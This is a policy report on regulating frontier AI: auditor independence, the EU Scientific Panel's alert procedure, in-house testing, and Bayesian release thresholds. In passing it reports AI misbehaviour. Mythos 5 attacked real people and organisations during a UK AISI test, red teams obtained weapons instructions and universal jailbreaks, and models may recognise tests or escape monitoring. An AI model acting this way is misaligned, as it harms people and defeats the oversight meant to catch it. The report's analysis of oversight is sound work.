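| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance, every year from 2028 | The developer's own safety framework | An audit report, though possibly a redacted one | Logs, transcripts, interview notes |
| California AB 1405 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law, if it chooses or has to have an audit | The state law concerned | Registration details and complaints about auditors | The report and all the evidence |
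| California SB 813 | The same kind of audit, by an auditor with state designation | Existing standards that the agency identifies | An annual account of the auditor's methods, governance and funding | The results and all the evidence |

### Who pays and who chooses

In most audits, the company under examination pays the auditor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, sees a possible conflict of interest in these contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The standard example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that research on financial auditing has found the same bias towards what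 the client's management wants in less extreme cases.

California allows the company to pay the auditor. AB 1405 allows "reasonable compensation", and SB 813 bars designated organisations from accepting fees that depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor may still hope that a favourable report will bring next year's contract. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. This limit would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. An auditor with five of them as its only clients, each paying the same amount, would depend on each for 20% of its income. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, at least for a while.

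Auditors who take no fee can have the same problem, because they need the developer's cooperation to do their work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's unpaid Hugging Face inquiry depended on free computing credits from OpenAI. An official should therefore ask whether an auditor depends on the developer for access, computing or future projects, as well as for fees.

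An auditor's earlier work for the company can also be a problem. Under AB 1405, auditors can't assess anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client, so an outside expert who helped a developer build its monitoring system couldn't later audit that system. AB 1405 also forbids business relationships that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence. It's less clear whether this rules out a firm such as Accenture, which both evaluates Anthropic's models and promotes its tools.

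The law restricts auditors who used to work for a developer more than those who later join one. People who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months can't take part in it. Nobody working on the audit may look for a job with the company until it ends, but they can accept one immediately afterward. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year. The legislature may have been wrong to drop that rule instead of the one on past work, because a former employee may be too lenient with old colleagues but also knows where the problems are, while an auditor who hopes for a job only has a reason to be lenient. However, the field is so small that either restriction would exclude many qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

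A company that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. Suppose a developer has a serious fault that a competent auditor would miss 20% of the time. If the developer hires one auditor, it has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it hires five in turn and shows the regulator only the best result, its chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. None of the five has to be corrupt or careless. California's registry wouldn't reveal this, because each auditor reports only to the client. A regulator should ask the developer to name every auditor it approached or hired in the past year, including any it dismissed before they finished, and should speak to those auditors.

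The regulator could prevent the problem by assigning the auditors itself. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on auditors of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experimental group, auditors were randomly assigned, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

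The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney a second time is also much easier than repeating a months-long audit of an AI company. But the experiment suggests that the auditors' incentives were a large part of the problem, and that a regulator can change them.

### What happened in New York City

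New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city doesn't require employers to reach 0.8 or to stop using a tool that falls short.

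The city therefore started with an agreed measure, which regulators of foundation models lack, but the results were still poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, less than 5% in each case. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their tool. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that most tools were fair or that employers with worse numbers decided the law didn't apply to them.

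In *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues looked for the causes by interviewing 16 experts and practitioners. After industry lobbying, the definition of a hiring tool had become so narrow that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and the companies that made the software. People in the field also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles among those who offered audits.

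In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found weaknesses in the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also tested the city's hotline for the law and found that 75% of their calls didn't reach the right department.

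Illinois will probably avoid some of these problems. Officials can check whether a company's revenue exceeds $500 million more easily than they can check how much software influences a hiring decision, and they will have only a few developers to follow. But Illinois auditors, like New York's, will need data that companies may not want to share. The Illinois criterion is also less useful for comparing companies than New York's impact ratios, because two developers that both followed their own frameworks may have promised very different things.

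### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation of auditors is one of two kinds of oversight that Brundage and colleagues propose. It would include a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality-control procedures. People without the qualification could still do technical work under supervision, which would help bring in academics. Accreditation is evidence that an auditor is capable of good work, but a qualified auditor can still be careless or give in to a client.

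The second proposal is a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An AI version would be a non-profit that could pay staff more than the government does, and its standards would need government approval. It would inspect audits, sometimes by having a second team repeat one with the same access, and could impose fines or withdraw accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside AI and auditing, and would let several governments appoint them, so that neither the industry nor a single government controls it.

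Repeating audits is the most valuable part of this plan because it tests the work itself. Financial auditing shows why this is needed. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, licensed firms in an old profession with detailed standards did these audits, and AI auditors have none of those advantages.

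California may go further than its September laws. In November, a panel of experts advising the governor recommended that the state license verification organisations and consider assigning them to companies. The panel also wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to pass these recommendations. Together they would address most of the weaknesses in AB 1405 and SB 813, but officials would still need to see the reports.

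### Expertise and speed, or false comfort

One reason to use private auditors is that governments are short of specialists. Private organisations can pay more, hire faster and change their methods without waiting for a new regulation. The AI Office's small safety team covers the whole EU, and an AAL-2 audit of one developer would take months. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors spread power over AI among more institutions. They still want governments to set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish bad work.

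The argument against relying heavily on an outside auditor is that an audit can reassure people without telling them much. Financial auditors speak of an "expectations gap", because the public thinks a clean audit means there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. The gap is likely to be wider for AI. Few people who read that a developer "passed its independent safety audit" will ask whether the auditor had access to the weights or whether the company wrote the criterion for passing. A developer can also use the report to argue that a regulator doesn't need to do its own checks.

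Unsettled audit criteria make this problem worse. An earlier version of SB 813, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety to develop standards for auditors' assessments. The final law instead has the agency identify existing standards with help from working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies. If those standards are vague, the state will have approved auditors without telling them what a company must do to pass.

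Auditors don't need a complete standard to find out whether a company did what it said, which is a good reason to have them audit specific claims. An auditor can establish whether the safety team approved a release before launch, whether the company reported all five runs of a test, or whether the tested model is the one customers use. These are the facts that a regulator finds hardest to check from outside, and a false answer would embarrass the auditor if someone repeated the work. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an auditor's opinion that the company's risks are "acceptable", because there is no agreed criterion for that.

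The officials in Illinois could therefore accept an AAL-2 finding that the developer ran the tests it had promised, if the auditor didn't depend on the company and had examined the models that matter. They shouldn't let the auditor decide whether those tests were enough. To judge that, they would need their own technical advice, perhaps from experts they appoint and pay.

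## Using independent experts to build the regulator's own understanding

Officials who don't want to rely on a private auditor to judge a developer's tests can consult outside experts, who can advise on methods before testing begins. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI warned that lower-budget tests may understate how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A regulator acting on this warning would set a minimum computing budget when commissioning such tests.

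Experts can also run tests for the regulator or explain what a developer has submitted. For example, people who knew the virology test that OpenAI used on o3 could see that the multiple-choice version hid an improvement. Warnings about risks that nobody asked about are the hardest service to buy, because the regulator can't describe those risks in a contract.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Union's Scientific Panel is a standing body that can do all of this. It advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)).

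The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for selecting members. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU member states or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, as long as suitable people apply.

Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, objected to these quotas, which member states had insisted on. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready for the job. The panel needed people who had uncovered the risks of advanced models from outside the leading companies, and earlier European expert groups had contained too many generalists. The Commission could have left a country out if the quota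 would have left gaps in the panel's expertise, but all 27 member states appear on its published list. The list also includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, and several people who evaluate advanced models for a living, so the quotas seem to have done less harm than Zenner feared.

What the panel can do depends on how many members agree.

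| Step | Support needed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing with developers or other outsiders | 3 members | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it, and the Commission publishes the conclusions |
| Ask the Commission to demand information from a developer | 20 members (one third) | The AI Office accepts or refuses within two weeks of a complete request |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 members (a simple majority) | The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete alert whether to act |

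A request for information starts with the rapporteur, the member who leads the task. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office can refuse, but must give reasons. If it agrees, the Commission can send the developer a formal request under Article 91. Only the rapporteur and up to two other members working on the task may read the reply, for a limited time and through a secure system.

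The limit on readers protects trade secrets, but it could make an alert harder to issue in a serious case. Suppose three panel members have read a developer's internal records, which show that its model can teach an amateur to grow a dangerous virus. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 must come from members who haven't seen the records, and the regulation doesn't make clear how much the three who have may tell them.

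### How a qualified alert works

Panel members can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground is useful for models trained with less computation than the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Such a model might be just as capable as those above the threshold, and an alert could lead the Commission to place it under the stricter rules.

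The alert must identify a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office can ask for more detail, and the two weeks don't start until that detail arrives. The office then either closes the alert or, after informing the AI Board, uses its powers to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. If it acts, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise it.

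The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert. This seems backwards, because a regulator that sets aside a warning from most of its own experts has more to explain than one that turns down a request for documents. It is also odd that the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A member who spends a month on an unrequested alert gets expenses at most, even though a regulator can't commission this kind of warning.

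*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission's full powers began a year later. But the panel had no members for the first ten of those twelve months.

The panel has since held two regular meetings, and a special one on 9 October about models escaping control, becoming harder to monitor and speeding up their own development. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members contributed questions to the AI Office's second round of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November they were still discussing what to work on first. As of late November, the Commission had not announced any qualified alert or published any opinion from the panel. The AI Office would have learned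 little from an alert about the summer's incidents, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the procedure doesn't work.

### Appointing experts to test a model

Articles 3 and 4 of Regulation 2026/1755 cover how the Commission appoints independent experts to test a model under Article 92.

To judge an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer being evaluated, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. If a testing firm worked for Google ten months ago and the Commission wants it to examine an OpenAI model, officials must consider the Google contract but can still appoint the firm. Each expert must make a declaration of interest and remain independent until the work ends.

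Officials must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission. The regulation gives no reason for this. A firm that depends on Commission contracts may be reluctant to disappoint the Commission, but it has also learned how the Commission works and what its officials need to know.

Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them. The theft of a key to METR's account in March shows why this check matters. Experts must also keep sensitive information available to the Commission, so that officials can still access it after the contract ends.

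The Commission can find experts in three ways:

- It can publish a call for applications and keep a standing list, from which it can then choose without another selection procedure.
- It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, after checking whether the appointment would compromise their current work for the panel.
- It can use ordinary public procurement.

A standing list would probably help most in an emergency, because officials could check qualifications before they needed anyone.

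A developer can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. It may submit "reasoned observations" that the expert isn't independent or qualified, and the Commission may end the appointment if these prove this "manifestly and unequivocally". Nothing in the article suspends the evaluation in the meantime, so a developer can't use objections to delay a test until after a release. But a developer with a reasonable worry, for example that the expert's firm is negotiating with a competitor, may find the standard of proof very hard to meet.

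The AI Office is also developing a way to score the external evaluators that developers use. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores would cover evaluators' qualifications and whether a developer has managerial, financial or operational influence over them. Participants suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The Commission could use similar scores to choose its own experts.

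### Building capacity in-house

The AI Office buys much of its testing expertise from contractors. The EU AI Act Newsletter describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth pays for software to test AI agents. The Commission has hired specialists including METR, according to The Irish Times (2026). SecureBio will spend three years on biological tests with partners including GovAI. It will adapt its existing virology test, write new tests for threats that current ones miss, and measure how human experts perform for comparison.

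The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice sets two sensible conditions for contractors. They must hold their risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office, so officials hear the arguments behind a threshold as well as the result. They must also build evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the tests.

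The office has been adding scientists of its own. By August 2026, more than a year and a half after the application deadline, it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, with responsibilities that include model testing (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). Abate is also listed as a member of the Scientific Panel. The panel should be able to tell the AI Office things it doesn't want to hear, so it would be better if one person didn't hold both positions. Staff from the office have also published research, including a paper in *Science* on how to make evaluations informative without overburdening developers (Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026)).

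The two Commission units that deal with AI regulation and advanced models had 71 staff between them in the summer of 2026, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The Commission also plans a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments, according to cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*. Banks, hospitals and energy companies could also learn from the results. The same article reports that in mid-June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and took more than two weeks to lift the order. A European platform that relied on Anthropic's connection to reach those models would have been unable to test them during that time.

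The United Kingdom started earlier and spent more. UK AISI, founded in 2023, says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. Its staff come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and have got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. The institute's expertise has also helped it get access to models. In May 2026 it was the only European authority that had tested Claude Mythos Preview directly. By then, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

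The institute's effect on safety is harder to judge. The time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any subject, rose from minutes to hours over several model generations, according to Computer Weekly. Developers may have improved their safeguards because of what the institute told them, or may have done so anyway.

Running tests in-house also makes the regulator responsible for accidents. In October the UK AISI published its inquiry into why Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. A regulator in that position would have to investigate its own conduct as well as the developer's model, and might want outsiders to carry out the investigation.

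### Which tests a public body should keep for itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, mostly in high-risk industries, to work out who should examine advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors, under public supervision, could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security, which are well established in other industries.

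They have three main reasons: the possible harm is large, the tests expose very sensitive information, and checking a developer's claims costs a lot. A government that leaves the deepest tests to private firms may save money, but it has to trust those firms about the results that matter most. The researchers estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work, as in nuclear safety. The two AI Office units would still be at the low end of that range after next year's hiring, and many of their staff do other work.

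This evidence comes from comparing industries, and nobody has tested the division of labour on AI. I would also hesitate to delegate governance audits, because officials who never read a company's internal records may not notice when its safety team has lost influence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how a regulator can use outside experts without depending on them. Its reviewers receive the raw data from drug trials and can rerun the company's analyses. On difficult applications, the agency also consults an advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists. They read papers from the company and from FDA staff, question both parties in public, and usually take a vote, which doesn't bind the agency.

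*Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for foundation models. Regulators would evaluate the critical safety evidence themselves, with support from third parties, and industry fees would help pay for this work. Merlin Stein worked on both *Safe before sale* and *Public vs Private Bodies*, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than if separate teams had produced them.

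The FDA seems to form its own judgment rather than defer to its advisory committees. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied its decisions from 2008 to 2015 and found that it went against 22% of its committees' recommendations, usually by being stricter. The best-known case of it being less strict is the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, none of the 11 committee members voted that the main favourable trial was adequate evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three committee members resigned.

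FDA staff form a view from the data before they ask anyone else, so they can recognise weak advice. An AI regulator can copy this order of work more easily than the results, because drug companies run trials to rules that took decades to develop, and the drug doesn't change afterwards. A committee that took six months to assess an AI model might deliver its advice after the developer had replaced the model.

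### Keeping the knowledge after the experts leave

Officials who read an expert's report learn what the expert concluded, but not how to judge the next model, which a different expert may assess.

Repeating a sample of results has the best evidence, because repeat measurements were among the changes that made pollution auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment. That evidence is about auditors' honesty rather than officials' learning, but staff who rerun a test also find out which settings change the result. The sample doesn't have to be large. If a contractor reports results for 50 tasks and five are wrong, rerunning ten tasks at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, and rerunning 20 has about a 93% chance. Because models vary from run to run, officials would need to try each task several times before blaming the contractor for a different result.

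The EU has also tried peer review. At a workshop in spring 2025, a network of evaluators reviewed third-party assessments, according to *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Peer review catches mistakes, but officials learn less from it unless they take part.

In joint testing, the regulator's staff work alongside the experts. Three members of the international network, including the AI Office, ran tests of AI agents' hacking skill in a 2025 exercise (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)). I know of no study that measured whether officials judged evidence better after joint testing.

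Research in psychology gives some indirect support for putting reasons in writing. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability and found that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know. Most of these were laboratory studies of fairly small decisions. More simply, written reasons let a new official at the regulator see why a predecessor accepted a test and notice when the reason no longer applies.

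The case for recording dissent rests mostly on examples such as aducanumab, where the published votes showed that the FDA had overruled its advisers. The EU regulation on the Scientific Panel doesn't require a record of minority views. It also allows a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects. If the panel's rules of procedure don't prevent it, an alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 could therefore look the same as a unanimous one, and a proposal that failed with 30 votes might never become public.

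Secondments, where one organisation lends staff to another, have the least evidence behind them. They could plausibly help because much of what a good tester knows never gets into a report. One of the AI Office's early safety recruits came from the British institute and presumably brought some of this knowledge. But a secondee from a developer would also learn what the regulator suspects, so borrowing staff from public institutes and universities is safer.

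### A small and well-paid field

Members of the Scientific Panel can't work for a developer during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Unlike the rules for appointed evaluators, this rule doesn't mention earlier contracts, although members must publish their interests. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The rule applies to members' own contracts and doesn't clearly cover their employers' contracts. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, whose staff are due to work inside OpenAI. The panel might also have to assess work by a member's colleagues, since Hjalmar Wijk has done research at METR, which the Commission has hired.

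None of this shows that anyone's advice is biased. A regulator that excluded everyone with such a history would lose many of the people who know how a developer works. Keeping them on the panel but off particular tasks is more practical, and the Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns members. Publishing who stayed out of each task and why would help.

Pay makes the shortage worse. Job advertisements for the AI Office offered between about $55,000 and $120,000, with little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office can hire only EU citizens, and some candidates took other jobs while it spent months processing their applications. The British institute can pay more than normal civil service rates. The EU can partly avoid these problems by using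 panel members and contractors, who keep their main jobs. Panel members also needn't be EU citizens. But part-time experts may be unavailable when they are needed urgently, for example if a model escapes.

### When the experts disagree

Experts consulted to settle a question may disagree. UK AISI and Anthropic, for example, disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. An official who isn't a specialist would do better to ask each side what result would change its mind, and commission that test if possible, than to just choose the more famous team.

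Some disagreements are about how much risk to accept, not about facts. Experts have no special authority on that question, and the regulator should answer it openly.

A majority vote is a reasonable way to decide whether to send an alert, because someone has to decide, but it is weaker evidence that the alert is right. If 31 members all rely on the same METR report, they may all repeat any mistake in it.

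### Whether company staff can speak freely

Experts learn a lot from a developer's employees, who know which tests failed and which results surprised people. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

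The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't yet tell which account is more accurate, and the two overlap because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. The effect on evidence is much the same either way, because other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator, and some will probably say less.

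Legal protection mostly covers reports to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients. The EU has a confidential Whistleblower Tool, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. But these routes suit someone who already believes the company has broken the law. An engineer who only thinks a test was badly designed is more likely to mention it in conversation with an evaluator.

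A regulator that sends experts into a company should first settle the terms on which they will talk to staff. The developer could agree in writing which subjects its staff may discuss, and promise not to treat an honest answer on those subjects as a breach of confidentiality. No manager should sit in on these conversations. The experts should also ask who has left the safety team since the last review, and try to speak to those people.

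## Acting on incomplete evidence

After testing and expert advice, a regulator must still decide what to do, usually without knowing whether the model is safe or dangerous. Waiting is also a decision, because the model is either on the market or kept off it in the meantime. Officials can at least write down how likely they think the danger is, the consequences of each kind of mistake, and which response fits each level of risk.

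### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The model passes a test that detects 60% of models with this capability and wrongly flags 5% of those without it.

Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would miss 40 of the dangerous models and pass 855 of the safe ones. Of the 895 models that pass, 40 would be dangerous, so the chance that this model is dangerous after passing is about 4.5%. If the test detected 90% of dangerous models, it would miss only 10, and the chance would fall to about 1.2%.

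Officials who have only the weaker test might run it again. If the errors in the two runs are independent, a second pass reduces the chance to about 1.9%. If the second run repeats the errors of the first, the same 895 models pass again and the chance is still 4.5%.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who asks a model 100 questions, adapting each to the previous answer, has run only one independent trial. Each independent trial starts from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Even then, two teams could miss the same capability if neither can fine-tune the model.

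Testers can measure the detection rate on a model known to have the capability, but Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, found that developers almost never report the result. The measured rate will be too high if the new model is better at recognising tests than the one used for the measurement.

If the model had failed the weaker test, the chance that it was dangerous would have risen to about 57%. That is a good reason to hold back the release. But there would still be a 43% chance of a false alarm, so officials should test again before they treat the danger as established.

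### Setting the cut-off

Suppose that wrongly delaying a safe model costs one-fiftieth as much as wrongly releasing a dangerous one. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of releasing it is 50*p* and the expected cost of delaying it is 1 − *p*. Release is the better choice when

*p* < 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%

| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Decision |
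|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Delay |
| One pass, 60% detection | 4.5% | Delay |
| One pass, 90% detection | 1.2% | Release |
| Two passes, 60% detection, independent errors | 1.9% | Release, but only just |
| Two passes, 60% detection, same errors | 4.5% | Delay |

Officials should check how easily the decision changes. If they had started from 11% instead of 10%, two independent passes would have left about 2.1%, and they would have delayed the release. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within one percentage point, so the two passes don't really settle whether to delay. A decision based on one pass on the better test is much more robust, because the starting estimate would have to exceed 16% to change it.

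How much testing is enough also depends on how much worse a wrongful release is than an unnecessary delay. Kaur considers a regulator that starts from even odds and thinks a wrongful release is 100 times as bad. It would need 915 harmless responses in a row to favour a harmful-response rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. If both rates were 100 times lower, it would need about 92,000.

Testers can measure the detection and false-alarm rates, at least in principle. The starting probability is partly a judgement, so independent experts should write down their estimate before they see the result. They should also judge whether two tests have independent errors. The cost ratio is a judgement about values, since it depends on how bad an attack would be and what people lose by waiting. Legislators, or a regulator accountable to them, should set it in advance for each type of harm. The developer can submit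 evidence on all of this, but it shouldn't choose the numbers, because it profits from a release and other people bear most of the harm.

Regulators in older industries already set acceptable levels of risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that the US aviation regulator, rather than manufacturers, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and define them by what a model can do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accepted capability thresholds as the practical choice because risk estimates were unreliable. But they wanted developers to derive these thresholds from a stated level of acceptable risk, and considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to define that level.

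The 2% cut-off is one such compromise. It applies to the chance that the model has a capability, so the cost ratio must account for everything else, including how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed.

A cut-off for each model doesn't limit the total risk either. If a regulator approved 20 models for release in a year, each with an independent 1.9% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 32%. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem that arises when developers compare a new model's risk with that of their previous model or a competitor's. Each increase can look small while the overall risk keeps rising. A regulator should therefore use a fixed baseline and keep a running total of the risk from the models it approves.

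### Responses from mildest to strongest

Officials can do more than allow or delay a model's release. The table lists the main options in EU law. Fines are last because they punish the developer instead of restricting the model. The options under Article 93 come from the European Commission's *Article 93* page.

| Response | Article of the AI Act | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | 91 | A link to a duty in the Act |
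| More testing | 92 | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Conditions | 93 | For measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern"; or commitments that the developer offers |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | A reason why the step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | 101 | A finding that the developer broke a rule or defied a request, intentionally or negligently |

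Conditions on release can be useful when the evidence is weak. Suppose the developer in the example offers the model only to vetted laboratories, which would prevent four-fifths of the expected harm if the model were dangerous. The cost ratio falls from 50 to 10 and the cut-off rises to about 9%, so the 4.5% chance of danger that remains after one weak test would be low enough for a limited release. Officials could then arrange a better test before they allow a wider one. But the calculation would no longer hold if the restriction failed, for example because someone stole the weights.

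If a developer offers such commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It can also require the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. This power doesn't extend to Article 55, which contains the main duties on systemic risk. Unless the developer volunteers safeguards against such a risk, the Commission therefore needs an evaluation before it can impose them. Oddly, Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation for a withdrawal or recall, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

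A fine penalises a company for breaking a rule but doesn't make its model safer, so it requires evidence of the breach rather than evidence that the model is dangerous. A company that hid a test result may deserve a fine even if its model is harmless, and a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any rule. When setting a fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the developer made. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

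In September 2026, the Commission's spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which calls a recall the strongest measure in the Act. By 6 December, the Commission had done no more than question OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The British and American testing institutes can ask for more tests or safeguards, but can't order a developer to withdraw a model.

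### The EU procedure for urgent measures and fines

Articles 5 to 9 of Regulation 2026/1755 set out what happens when the European Commission moves towards a fine. They also let it order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

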